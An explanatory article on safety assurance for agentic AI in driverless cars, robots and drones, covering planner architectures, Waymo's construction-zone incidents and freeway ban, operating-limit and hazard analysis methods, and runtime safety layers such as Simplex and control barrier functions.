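# Assuring the safety of agentic AI in autonomous vehicles, robots and drones

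## What agentic driving, robot and drone systems are, and what assuring them means

An agentic system repeatedly observes its surroundings, decides what to do and acts towards a goal, choosing its own intermediate steps. Driverless taxis, newer factory and household robots, and some drones work this way. A person sets the destination or errand, and the machine works out the lane changes, grasps or flight path. Engineers used to write the planner, the part that decides what to do next, as explicit rules and search procedures. Increasingly, the planner is a neural network that learns its behaviour from training data, and nobody can read through it line by line.

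Assurance means giving people good reason to believe that such a machine will hurt people very rarely, if at all. Its methods suit learned planners poorly because they were developed for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants, whose designers could explain what each critical part did and why.

### The loop

Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, describe the common pattern as a four-step cycle. The system observes sensor data and the results of its last action, reasons about what to do, acts by issuing a command or calling a tool, and updates its memory with what happened. It repeats the cycle until the task ends.

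Each action in the loop changes what the system sees next, whereas a program that labels photographs can get one wrong without changing the next. Al-Refai and colleagues point out that errors in the loop can therefore accumulate and that some actions have irreversible effects. If a planner picks the right step 99 times in 100 and its mistakes are independent, it will get through a 20-step errand without a mistake only about 82% of the time. Real systems can do better, because they may notice a mistake and correct it, or worse, because a mistake stored in memory carries forward. Software can often try again, but Srikanth Thirumalai, vice president of onboard software at the robotaxi company Waymo, observes in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that a physical machine has no refresh button.

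### One decision in three designs

Someone might ask a one-armed robot to clear a cup from a bench while a colleague's hand is resting 12 centimetres from the cup. The robot then has to either reach immediately or wait.

In a modular stack, separate programs each pass on a result that an engineer can read. A perception module turns the camera image into a list of objects and their positions, such as a cup and a person's hand. A prediction module estimates where the hand will be over the next second or two. The planner compares possible paths for the robot arm, rejects every path that comes within, say, 20 centimetres of the hand, finds none left, and waits. When the hand withdraws, the planner picks a path and a controller converts it into joint angles and then motor currents, many times a second. If the arm does hit the hand, engineers should be able to tell from the logs whether perception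 missed the hand or prediction misjudged its movement. However, each hand-over discards information. If perception passes on only the label "hand", the planner can't account for the person looking the other way. Upkeep is another drawback. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes stacks of many small specialised models as unmaintainable at scale.

A second design puts a language model on top of conventional controllers. The model receives the picture, the request and a list of functions that engineers have written, such as "move above object", "grasp" and "wait". It writes out a sequence of these functions and ordinary motion software carries them out, so the model never controls the motors directly. Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2 can fill this role. Hansen and Xu's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* says it plans multi-step tasks, can call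 user-defined functions, and hands movement to a lower-level model. According to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, it can also steer Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, to fetch a snack. Plans in words are easy to inspect, but a missing step such as "wait" can be hard to notice because the plan still reads smoothly.

The third design is the vision-language-action model (VLA), a single neural network that takes in images and language and outputs physical actions. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides a typical VLA into a perception module, a "brain" and an action module. The brain is now usually a pretrained vision-language model, which is a network trained on images and text together. In the cup example, the network receives the camera image, the request and the robot's joint positions, and outputs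 numbers for how far to move and turn the hand and how wide to open the gripper. Some VLAs divide each range of movement into bins and choose a bin much as a language model chooses its next word. Others generate continuous values, which gives smoother motion but is harder to learn.

A VLA need not contain an explicit list of objects that includes the hand, or a rule to wait. If the arm holds back, it does so because training made small movements likely for images like this one. Many VLAs also save computation by producing actions in chunks that each cover several moments. If a chunk covers half a second and the colleague's hand moves after a tenth of a second, the remaining 0.4 seconds of motion are based on an out-of-date image unless something else interrupts. Developers accept these drawbacks because a VLA that starts from a model trained on internet-scale data can often handle objects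 and requests that its robot training never included, and hand-built pipelines have handled these poorly.

A system's design determines where checks can be added. In a modular stack, they can go wherever one module passes its output to the next, and with a language-model planner, they can go at the list of steps. With a pure VLA, the dependable place for a check is the output, which includes the movement but not the reason for it.

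### Three systems in late 2026

Working machines mix these designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system, the Waymo Driver, in which one learned component fuses camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data for quick reactions, while a vision-language model adds slower judgement. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, the vision-language model can prompt the car to take another route. Another network predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car, which a separate validation layer checks and can reject. Waymo reports that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and too weak in spatial awareness to drive on their own, so they only supply hints. This is Waymo's account of its own product, and the company competes with firms that rely on a single end-to-end network.

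Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid robot runs Gemini Robotics 2.5, a VLA introduced on 10 November (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*). A reasoning model plans the steps from instructions and camera video, and the VLA generates the movement commands, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, which relays a report by Ars Technica. Learned models thus choose both the steps and the motions. Google reports a 96% success rate at Mercedes-Benz factories. UA.News says the robots assemble components there, but the Russian technology site iXBT, in *Передовые гуманоидные роботы уже трудятся на заводах Mercedes-Benz* (2026), says they sort parts at Kecskemét in Hungary and Sindelfingen in Germany.

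*UAVs Meet Agentic AI* (Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee, 2025) describes a general design for an agentic drone rather than a product on sale. It splits the drone into layers for perception, cognition, control and communication, and writes the first three as functions. The perception layer turns sensor data *s* into a description of the scene, *o* = Φ(*s*). In the cognition layer, a policy, which may be learned, uses the goal *g* and that description to pick an action, *a* = π(*g*, *o*). The control layer turns the action and the drone's current state *x* into motor inputs, *u* = Γ(*a*, *x*). Γ is typically a conventional feedback method, though it can be a neural network. In a drone with a learned policy and a conventional controller, the policy decides where to fly and what to inspect, while older, well-understood software keeps the aircraft level.

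### Why a good average is not assurance

The 96% figure is the share of tasks completed. It doesn't show whether the other 4% ended with a part in the wrong bin or a robot arm in someone's way. A safety engineer cares far more about the second kind of failure than about the overall completion rate.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call a system assured when there are good reasons to believe that it will not show certain harmful behaviours, or will do so very rarely, with "rarely" defined by a number, such as once in a million demands. Assurance is the process of justifying that belief, so that it is rational to hold and later experience is likely to confirm it. An excellent record does not by itself provide this justification, because it can be the result of luck.

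A driving record can prove little about harms as rare as fatal accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby put the fatal accident rate on American roads at a little over 10 per billion miles. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. At the human rate, we would expect about two fatal accidents over that distance, and a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a one in seven chance of having none. So even a record with no deaths could not, alone, establish that the cars are ten times safer in that respect. Serious injuries are more common and so easier to count, and Waymo claims a more than tenfold reduction in crashes that cause them, compared with human drivers. That is useful evidence, though it comes from the company itself.

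The tenfold figure is also an average over every kind of road and situation. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo replied that the recent encounters had caused no injuries or collisions. The tenfold claim and the ban can both be well founded, because a fleet can have few serious crashes per mile and still handle one situation badly, putting the people who work in it at risk.

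Airliners are allowed roughly one critical failure in a billion flight hours, a rate far too low for any test programme to confirm. Engineers meet this target by examining the design until they have strong grounds to think it contains few or no faults, and then testing it as well. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is currently infeasible to understand learned models this well. They prefer to trust the model as little as possible and surround it with simpler components that engineers can assure. The alternative is to try to make the model itself trustworthy through training, fine-tuning and examination. They concede that a car needs some of each, because a component that guards against collisions has to detect other vehicles, which usually requires another learned model.

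### Broken parts and insufficient designs

A component failure occurs when a part stops doing what its specification requires, such as when one motor on a four-rotor drone seizes in flight. Engineers have long experience with these failures. They estimate how often the part fails, fit a sensor to detect the failure, and add a spare where the weight allows.

Waymo's trouble with road works is of another kind. In June 2026, CBS News reports, the company recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis because their software had several times failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones in Arizona and California. The reported defect involves no broken part. The software ran, and what Waymo had built was not good enough for the situation. The term for this is functional insufficiency, and the car industry has a separate safety standard for it. (Usage varies: Bloomfield and Rushby count an unreliable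 learned model as a source of component failure.)

The distinction matters because the usual remedies stop working. A second copy of the same model will misread the same cones. A repair is also hard to confirm, because nobody can inspect the model and see that the weakness is gone. According to the DMV, the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar ones in May. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that three cars entered a construction zone on 5 November, and on 6 November another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic.

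The same case illustrates the field's basic terms. A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. A driverless car moving through a closed lane is a hazard whether or not a worker is there. The operational design domain, or ODD, is the stated set of places, weather, speeds and tasks in which a system is supposed to work. The ban in effect removed freeways from Waymo's ODD in California. A safety layer is a simpler component between planner and motors that can alter or refuse the planner's commands. Waymo's validation layer sits there, but Waymo describes it as AI-based, so it needs assuring too. If it uses the same picture of the road as the planner, and the closure is missing from that picture, it may well pass a trajectory into the closed lane. A fallback is what the system does when it cannot safely continue its task, such as pulling over. A safety case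 is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### How the three domains differ

| | Driverless cars | Robots | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available to react | About 2 seconds (obstacle 60 m ahead at 65 mph) | About 0.3 seconds (hand 30 cm from an arm moving at 1 m/s) | About 1 second (wire 10 m ahead at 10 m/s) |
| Is stopping safe? | Usually at the kerb; not in a live freeway lane | Usually for a fixed arm; a walking robot can fall, and a gripper can trap a hand | Not in the air: it must land, or hover while the battery drains |
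| People at risk | Passengers, other road users, road workers | Co-workers; in homes, residents and visitors | People below and in other aircraft |
| Control over surroundings | Low, though maps and traffic law help | High behind factory barriers, low in homes | Low: wind, wires, loss of satellite positioning |
| Who approves the system | Vehicle and road authorities, such as California's DMV | Mostly the manufacturer and the site's owner, under machinery and workplace law | Aviation authorities |

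These illustrative times are distance divided by speed and leave out braking. They show that the slowest machine can have the least time, because people stand close to it. Sapkota and colleagues give 100 milliseconds as an example limit on a drone's computing delay. In that time, the car in the table travels almost three metres, and the arm covers a third of its distance to a person. Delay is a current concern for robots because Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, so its commands have to cross a network. Google DeepMind (2026) also offers a smaller VLA, from the previous generation, that runs on the robot.

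One method that can be applied to all three kinds of system is a monitor that halts the machine whenever a movement would break a limit. This covers a great deal in a fenced factory cell. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that BMW used additional barriers and partitions in its ten-month trial of the Figure 02 humanoid at Spartanburg, South Carolina. Behind a barrier, stopping a robot mostly just delays production. Without one, the monitor has to recognise a toddler or a pan of hot oil before it can determine that a limit applies. The same article gives Figure's own result that its robots completed 56% of trials of household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes. This measures competence rather than safety, but it shows how different a home is from a factory cell.

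On the road, the monitor could fail to recognise the construction zone, as Waymo's software did, or fail to find somewhere to stop. A car that halts in a live lane endangers the drivers behind it. CBS News lists robotaxis that shut down during a power outage in San Francisco among Waymo's earlier difficulties. A drone can hardly halt, so its monitor is useful only if there is a landing place and enough battery to reach it. Most of the work therefore concerns what happens after the monitor intervenes.

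How a machine is approved determines who can correct a mistake once it is in use. The DMV restricted Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits five days after the second incident, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). A factory robot usually has no such operating permit for an authority to restrict, so the manufacturer or site owner has to act first.

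## Setting the operating limits and finding the hazards

Anyone with a map can check whether a Waymo car is obeying California's freeway ban, but most limits in an operational design domain (ODD) are harder to define. For example, a developer may intend a car to drive only in good weather. Software can check this only by comparing a measurement with a number, so someone has to choose what to measure and what number to set as the limit.

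### From a phrase to a number

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) analyses the hazards of automated valet parking, where a driver leaves the car at a drop-off point and the car finds a space by itself. The paper first graphs the abilities the car needs and what each depends on. Detecting an obstacle, for instance, depends on the weather, the lighting and the angle of the sun. The paper then takes a hazard, such as a possible collision with a pedestrian hidden behind an object, and traces the events that could lead to it and follow from it. A fault tree breaks the causes into basic events joined by "and" and "or" links, and each basic event points to conditions worth measuring.

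Each condition then gets a unit and boundaries. Rain is light below 0.25 cm/h and heavy from 0.77 cm/h. Fog has five grades, and the worst begins when visibility drops below 60 metres. Low speed is anything under 31 km/h. A car-park ODD could combine these limits as rain below 0.77 cm/h, visibility of at least 60 metres and speed under 31 km/h. The car would be inside the ODD only while all three conditions held at its current time and place.

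The numbers can be wrong. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also use decision trees, which are learned sets of if-then rules, to refine the boundaries from simulated runs. If the units in their table are right, two of the resulting rules put a car driving over 57 km/h in very heavy rain inside the ODD when visibility is below about 2.6 kilometres, but outside it when visibility is better. Worse visibility shouldn't make driving safer, so the rules probably reflect a quirk of the simulated data. An engineer needs to review boundaries like these before a car relies on them.

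### Noticing the exit

Al-Refai and colleagues note that ISO 21448, the car industry's standard on functional insufficiencies, emphasises detecting when a system has left its ODD and triggering a safe fallback. A monitor should react before the system reaches the edge of its ODD, because the machine needs time and space to respond.

Drone operators handle this by drawing two boundaries. JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024), guidance from an international group of aviation authorities, defines a "flight geography" where the drone normally flies and a "contingency volume" around it. Entering the contingency volume is always abnormal, and the operator's procedures have to bring the drone back. There is also a buffer on the ground beyond that volume in case the drone comes down. Suppose a drone flies at 25 metres per second, detects a crossing one second late,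 has a position error of 3 metres and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It could end up about 90 metres past the boundary (25 metres from the delay, 3 from the position error and 62.5 from braking), so a 50-metre contingency volume would be too thin.

The same idea works for weather. A car with a 60-metre visibility limit might start looking for a place to stop when visibility falls to 100 metres, and resume only once it is back above 150. The gap between 100 and 150 metres prevents the car from switching in and out of service as the fog drifts.

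### Three ways to look for hazards

Operating limits protect only against hazards that someone has identified. Under the functional safety standard ISO 26262, car makers look for hazards through hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), which starts from a list of functions and what happens when each one malfunctions. Engineers rate each malfunction for severity (how badly it could hurt someone), exposure (how often the car is in a situation where it matters) and controllability (how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm). These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development.

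For a self-parking car that fails to brake for a pedestrian, an engineer might rate severity 2 out of 3 because the car is slow, exposure 4 out of 4 because car parks are full of pedestrians, and controllability 3 out of 3, the worst rating, because nobody is at the wheel. These ratings give level C. If an attentive driver could usually brake in time, controllability would drop to 2 and the level to B. HARA is the best choice when the functions are few and stable and engineers need to decide how much effort each deserves. It is weaker when the planner makes a bad decision without any malfunction.

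System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, is better suited to analyzing hazards caused by bad choices. An analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws a diagram showing who or what commands each part of the system and what feedback comes back. Each command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller doesn't give it when needed, gives it when it is dangerous, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or stops it too soon. Finally, the analyst looks for reasons the controller might do any of these.

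Bloomfield and Rushby recommend looking beyond broken parts because many disasters come from unexpected interactions between components that work as specified. They cite Jatho and colleagues, who applied STPA to a prescription-drug monitoring system and a face recognition system used in criminal justice. In both cases they found previously unrecognised hazards involving people and institutions as well as software. However, STPA takes more judgement than HARA, and two competent teams can produce different lists of hazards.

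ISO 21448, also known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), organises the search for hazards by dividing scenarios into four areas: known and safe, known and hazardous, unknown and hazardous, and unknown and safe. Developers shrink the known hazardous area by improving the system or narrowing its ODD, and they shrink the unknown hazardous area by looking for scenarios they have not yet identified. A construction-zone layout that a robotaxi misreads starts as unknown and hazardous. Once engineers identify it, it becomes known but stays hazardous until they have a fix that works.

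The division is most useful for deciding whether a team has searched enough. If testers log 1,000 unusual encounters and 30 of them are of a kind seen only once, a standard statistical estimate (Good–Turing) gives about a 3% chance that the next unusual encounter will be of a new kind. The estimate assumes that future encounters resemble those in the log, and it can't show whether the new kind will be dangerous.

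### A drone through SORA

JARUS's SORA method avoids much of this searching by focusing on what happens if the operator loses control, whatever the cause. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, added the current edition, 2.5, to its guidance in September 2025, and Britain uses an adapted version.

For example, a drone one metre across, with a top speed of 25 metres per second, might inspect suburban roofs out of its pilot's sight. It would fly below 500 feet in uncontrolled airspace, away from airports, over an area with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre.

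| Step | What determines it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Initial ground risk | Size, top speed, people below | Class 5 |
| Final ground risk | Credit of 1 because buildings shelter most people | Class 4 |
| Air risk | Low flight in uncontrolled airspace over an urban area | ARC-c |
| Required assurance | Ground class 4 combined with ARC-c | SAIL IV |

The speed in the first step is the highest the designer allows, even if the drone flies more slowly on the day. The sheltering credit requires that the drone is unlikely to break through the roof of a normal house. ARC, the air risk class, rises from a to d with the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft. A flow chart from Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, puts flights like this one in ARC-c over urban areas and ARC-b over rural ones. SAIL, the Specific Assurance and Integrity Level, runs from I to VI and sets how strongly the operator must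 demonstrate each of 17 safety objectives.

By a rough calculation, one point of ground risk changes how often the drone can acceptably lose control by about a factor of ten. EASA's *AMC & GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) puts the area in which a crashing drone of this size endangers people at 6.5 square metres. At 5,000 people per square kilometre, that area contains 0.0325 people on average. JARUS aims for fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. If every hit were fatal, the drone would just meet that target by losing control once in about 32,500 hours. If buildings protected nine people in ten, once in about 3,250 hours would be enough.

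In this example, though, the sheltering credit makes no difference by itself, because ground classes 4 and 5 both give SAIL IV when combined with ARC-c. To reach SAIL III, the operator would also need to reduce the air risk. Placing observers who can watch the sky and talk to the pilot lowers the air risk by one class, to ARC-b, which gives SAIL III with ground class 4. At SAIL III a national authority may accept the designer's own statement that the design complies, whereas at SAIL IV EASA expects to verify the design.

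SORA gives a definite answer because it needs only a few facts about the drone, the people below and the airspace. As a result, it reveals little about the planner's choices. For example, a drone hovering a metre from someone's face on a balcony would probably still count as under control if it stayed inside its permitted volume. None of the 17 objectives specifically addresses learned software, although several deal with human error. JARUS also leaves out privacy, damage to critical infrastructure, collisions between drones, and risk to people taking part in the operation.

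### "Clear the table"

Figures like weight and population density can't determine the worst outcome for a household robot, because the harm depends heavily on what the robot picks up and where it puts it. Suppose someone tells a one-armed robot to clear the table after dinner. The losses to prevent are injury and damage to belongings. The planner issues three kinds of command (grasp, carry and put down) and gets feedback from a camera and from sensors in the gripper. STPA then gives twelve places to look for unsafe commands.

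| Command | Missing when needed | Given when unsafe | Wrong time or order | Too long or too short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | Takes the plates but leaves a knife within a toddler's reach | Picks up a lit candle | Reaches for a plate while a diner is holding it | Keeps tightening on a glass until it breaks |
| Carry | Leaves a hot pan hanging above a child | Carries a knife point-first past someone | Sets off before the grip is firm | Keeps moving after someone steps into the way |
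| Put down | Holds a heavy dish until the grip fails | Drops someone's tablets in the bin | Lets go before the dish reaches the worktop | Opens the gripper only halfway, so a mug tips over |

Each entry becomes a rule that the robot must satisfy. Some rules are easy to measure, such as "Do not close the gripper within 20 centimetres of a hand", provided the robot can reliably find hands. There is no comparable measurement for "Do not throw away anything that someone needs". The robot might mistake a half-empty strip of tablets for packaging and put it in the bin with a perfectly controlled movement. Its camera would then show a clear table, as the person asked, and the mistake might go unnoticed until the next dose was due.

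The twelve cells are a complete set for these three commands, but the situations considered within them are not. If an analyst considers 20 kinds of object, five positions for people and four states such as hot or fragile, each cell has 400 combinations and the twelve cells together have 4,800. Including whether each object belongs to a guest doubles the total. The list still covers only the objects and states the analyst chose. A family may have an insulin pen, a hearing aid or a dead relative's ashes on the table, and a new instruction such as "get the room ready for the baby" requires commands that the analysis didn't include.

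A robot can physically injure someone in only a few ways: it can hit, crush, cut, burn or poison them. Engineers can therefore guard against many collisions without listing every scene, by limiting the robot's speed and force near any person, whatever the person is doing there. This approach works less well for cuts and burns, since the robot has to recognise that an object is sharp or hot, and it fails for the tablets, where the harm comes from what the object means to somebody. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that AI introduces entirely new hazards when it replaces human perception, language and judgement, and they put new methods of hazard analysis on their research agenda. The tablets are a small example of why new methods are needed. An analyst using STPA can find the problem if they think of medicine, but no method here guarantees that they will.

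### Limits that are hard to sense

Cars also have limits that are easy to state but hard to check. "Do not enter deep standing water" is a sensible rule, but a camera image shows the water's surface and not its depth, so a flooded dip can look like a wet road. A rain gauge isn't enough either, because water can collect after the rain has stopped. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance identify a wet road surface as a condition that affects braking, but their table of numerical boundaries covers only rain, fog, snow, light and speed. JARUS lists among its objectives that operators define measurable environmental conditions for safe flight and keep to them. The main difficulty in doing the same for standing water is finding something to measure.

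Temporary closures are hard for another reason. People decide on them and may signal them with cones, a parked police car or a wave of the hand. Waymo's recalls over flooded roads and construction zones involved both kinds of limit. An ODD monitor that shares the planner's perception adds little here. Suppose the planner misses one closure in 100. An independent monitor that also misses one in 100 would leave about one in 10,000 undetected, but a monitor that fails in 90% of the cases where the planner does would leave about one in 111.

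The most dependable remedy is to restrict the task. Instead of "clear the table", the robot could accept only "put the plates and cups in this dishwasher" and leave everything else where it is. The list of intended objects is then short enough for a HARA, and the robot no longer has to handle the tablets, though it could still mistake them for crockery. The restriction also removes much of the appeal of a robot that understands ordinary speech. A manufacturer could start with the narrow task and widen it as evidence accumulates, which seems better than promising a general helper and learning only after it is in people's kitchens which requests it can't handle safely.

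Splitting the ODD into smaller parts, each with its own limits, sensors and test evidence, loses less. Bloomfield and Rushby include these "micro-ODDs" among the ways to reduce reliance on perception. Under SORA, if one assessment covers a drone's route over farmland and a suburb, the suburb sets the ground risk for the whole route. Assessed separately, a farmland leg with fewer than 50 people per square kilometre has ground risk class 3 and, in ARC-b, needs only SAIL II. Splitting the ODD helps only where the machine can reliably recognise which part it is in. A drone can identify its leg from its position, but a car has more difficulty recognising "road works with a person directing traffic".

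Developers can also have the machine estimate its own reliability as conditions change. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance propose using a Bayesian network, a model of how uncertain quantities influence one another. Their network combines uncertainty about the training data, the neural network and the surroundings. It takes the car's current measurements and returns an expected chance of correct detection and a variance, which shows how far to trust that figure. Suppose the expected chance is 97% both on a dry afternoon and in sleet at dusk, but the plausible range is 96–98% in the afternoon and 80–99% in the sleet. A monitor that required the bottom of the range to be at least 95% would let the car continue in the afternoon and stop it in the sleet.

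Such a monitor is useful for conditions that engineers already know are difficult. It offers less protection against conditions they didn't anticipate, because the network contains only the variables they gave it. For example, on a clear morning after a storm, the light, visibility and rainfall could all be well within their limits as the car drives into a flooded underpass.

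## Putting a safety layer between the planner and the motors

Once engineers have defined a limit in terms of something a sensor can measure, a safety layer can enforce it no matter what the planner commands. Engineers call this runtime assurance because the layer checks the planner's commands while the machine is running.

Auto GCAS, a well-known safety layer, protects human pilots. In May 2016 a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS detected that a crash was imminent, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It needed information about where the aircraft was heading, but not about the cause of the dive. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with this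 rescue because the same arrangement can protect a machine controlled by a neural network.

### Switching while there is still time

The classic design is the Simplex architecture. It has an advanced controller, such as a learned planner, that does the job well but hasn't been proved safe. It also has a trusted controller that does much less, often only stopping, and is simple enough to verify. A decision module chooses which one commands the motors.

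At each step, the decision module predicts where the advanced controller's proposed command would take the machine. It then checks whether the trusted controller could still keep the machine safe from that point on. If it could, the command goes through. Otherwise, the trusted controller takes over.

Because vehicles have inertia, a safety layer has to check more than whether the next position is safe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. They therefore distinguish the states that break no rule from the smaller set of states from which the machine can keep following the rules. The decision module has to keep the machine inside the smaller set.

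Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 10 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s². It needs 12.5 metres to stop. But 0.3 seconds may pass between the last check and the moment the brakes take effect, and the planner might be accelerating the car at 2 m/s² during that time. The car would then cover 3.1 metres, reach 10.6 m/s and need another 14 metres to stop, so the module has to switch to braking at least 17.1 metres from the wall. If it switched at 12.5 metres, with no allowance for the delay, the car would hit the wall at about 6 m/s.

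Simplex guarantees that the machine never breaks the stated rule, whatever the planner outputs, under four assumptions. The machine must start in a safe state, the trusted controller must be able to keep it safe from every state the module accepts, the module must switch in time, and the model of how the machine moves must be right. None of these assumptions concerns the planner, so engineers don't have to repeat the proof each time they retrain it, which is a large advantage with learned planners because developers update them often. Simplex doesn't guarantee that the machine will reach its destination.

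Designers also have to decide when the planner gets control back. If it regains control as soon as the danger has passed, it may steer back towards the same hazard, making the machine switch repeatedly between controllers. This switching wears out the motors and throws passengers about. Auto GCAS avoids it by holding its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

### Trusting neither controller

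A backup controller that only has to stop one car is fairly easy to verify, but verification is much harder when a dozen robots are moving among one another and each one's escape route depends on the others. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) remove the need to verify the backup controller in advance by checking its plans as it produces them.

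The advanced controller proposes one command. A backup planner, which may itself be a neural network, then writes a sequence of commands that starts with that one and leaves the machine in a state it can safely maintain, such as parked at the roadside or flying in circles. The decision module simulates the whole sequence. If the sequence is safe throughout, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If it isn't, or if the check takes too long, the module discards it and carries out the next command from the last sequence that passed.

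The machine therefore always has an escape plan that the module has already checked, and only another checked plan can replace it. Mehmood and colleagues prove that this keeps the system safe even if both controllers are wrong. The proof requires a safe plan at the start, a decision module that accepts only plans that stay safe indefinitely, and a model that covers every disturbance the machine will meet.

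A module that rejected every proposal would satisfy the proof but be useless. A second theorem therefore shows that the planner keeps full control when each of its commands leaves a way out, the backup planner finds a way out whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan. Real components won't always meet these conditions, so some interventions will be unnecessary.

In one simulation, 12 robots crossed a circle to reach the opposite side. The module rejected ten proposals, every robot arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, against a permitted minimum of 1.7. In another, F-16s flew towards one another using neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. The networks were meant for pairs of aircraft, and when three flew together, two passed within 175 feet of each other. Black-Box Simplex kept the three at least 1,602 feet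 apart, above the required 1,500. With four aircraft, the networks alone kept them safe, at least 5,342 feet apart, but Black-Box Simplex let them come within 1,600 feet of each other and fly much straighter routes.

Computing time could limit this approach. Checking seven robots with small disturbances took about two milliseconds, but the F-16 simulation ran only about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft. If one laptop simulated 15 aircraft in turn, it could look only about seven seconds ahead in the two seconds between decisions. The aircraft would stay safe on their stored plans, but those plans would override the planner more often. The F-16 tests also used the same flight model for the aircraft and for the predictions, so they can't show what happens when the model is wrong.

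### The aviation standard

The standards organisation ASTM covers runtime assurance for uncrewed aircraft in F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The standard allows a designer to use a component that doesn't meet aviation's normal development rules, such as a learned autopilot, if assured components surround it. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor looks for dangerous behaviour, and a switch hands control to a recovery function if the monitor detects any.

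The designer sets two boundaries. Crossing the outer one counts as a failure of the system, and crossing the inner one triggers the recovery. The gap between them has to be wide enough for the whole recovery, including the delays. Suppose a drone must never go below 30 metres. If it is descending at 5 m/s, takes a second to detect the problem and switch, and can slow its descent at 2.5 m/s², it loses 5 metres before the recovery starts and 5 more during it, so the trigger has to be at 40 metres or higher.

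ASTM's most useful rule is that the system bounds the drone's behaviour only where the monitor and the recovery function both work. If a laser altimeter is reliable for 95% of a drone's flying time, and the battery is strong enough for an emergency climb for 95% of it, the drone could be protected for as little as 90% of the time, because the two 5% periods might not overlap. The designer has to work out the conditions in which both work and keep the drone within them.

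Meeting the standard doesn't prove that a drone is safe. Designers still need to develop the assured components as rigorously as the hazard demands, and ASTM warns them not to use the method to make up for a poor planner. The method is meant to let them upgrade the planner after certification with fewer changes to the approval.

### Tightening the limit gradually

A switch may leave the planner in full control until the last moment and then brake as hard as possible. A control barrier function instead restricts the planner gradually.

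For the car and the wall, let *d* be the distance to the wall, *v* the speed and *b* the braking the car can always achieve. The stopping distance is *v*²/(2*b*), so the distance to spare is

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*).

The car can still stop as long as *h* is zero or more. Nagumo's theorem, which Hobbs and colleagues use to verify safe sets, implies that *h* will never become negative if it isn't falling whenever it equals zero. This condition does nothing until the boundary, so a control barrier function applies a stricter one all the time:

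d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*.

Here α is a constant that the designer chooses. The spare distance can shrink quickly when there is plenty of it, more slowly as it runs out, and not at all when it reaches zero. Moving α*h* to the left and multiplying both sides by *e*^(α*t*) turns the left side into the rate of change of *h* × *e*^(α*t*), so that product never falls. Therefore *h*(*t*) ≥ *h*(0) × *e*^(−α*t*), and *h* stays positive if it starts positive.

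To turn this into a limit on the planner, note that *d* falls at rate *v*, while *v* changes at the rate of the commanded acceleration *a*. This gives d*h*/d*t* = −*v* − *va*/*b*. Putting that into the condition and rearranging gives

*a* ≤ −*b* + α*bh*/*v*.

With *d* = 20 m, *v* = 10 m/s, *b* = 4 m/s² and α = 1 per second, the spare distance is 20 − 12.5 = 7.5 metres. The limit is −4 + (4 × 7.5)/10, or −1 m/s². If the planner's command is to brake at 2 m/s², the filter passes it unchanged. If the command is to speed up, the filter replaces it with the nearest permitted command, which is to brake at 1 m/s².

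| Distance to wall at 10 m/s | Spare distance *h* | Highest acceleration permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 17.5 m | +3 m/s² |
| 25 m | 12.5 m | +1 m/s² |
| 20 m | 7.5 m | −1 m/s² |
| 15 m | 2.5 m | −3 m/s² |
| 12.5 m | 0 m | −4 m/s² (full braking) |

A smaller α makes the filter act earlier. At 20 metres, α = 0.5 would require braking at 2.5 m/s², while α = 2 would still allow the car to accelerate at 2 m/s². Both values are safe in theory, because the filter never requires more than full braking while *h* is zero or more.

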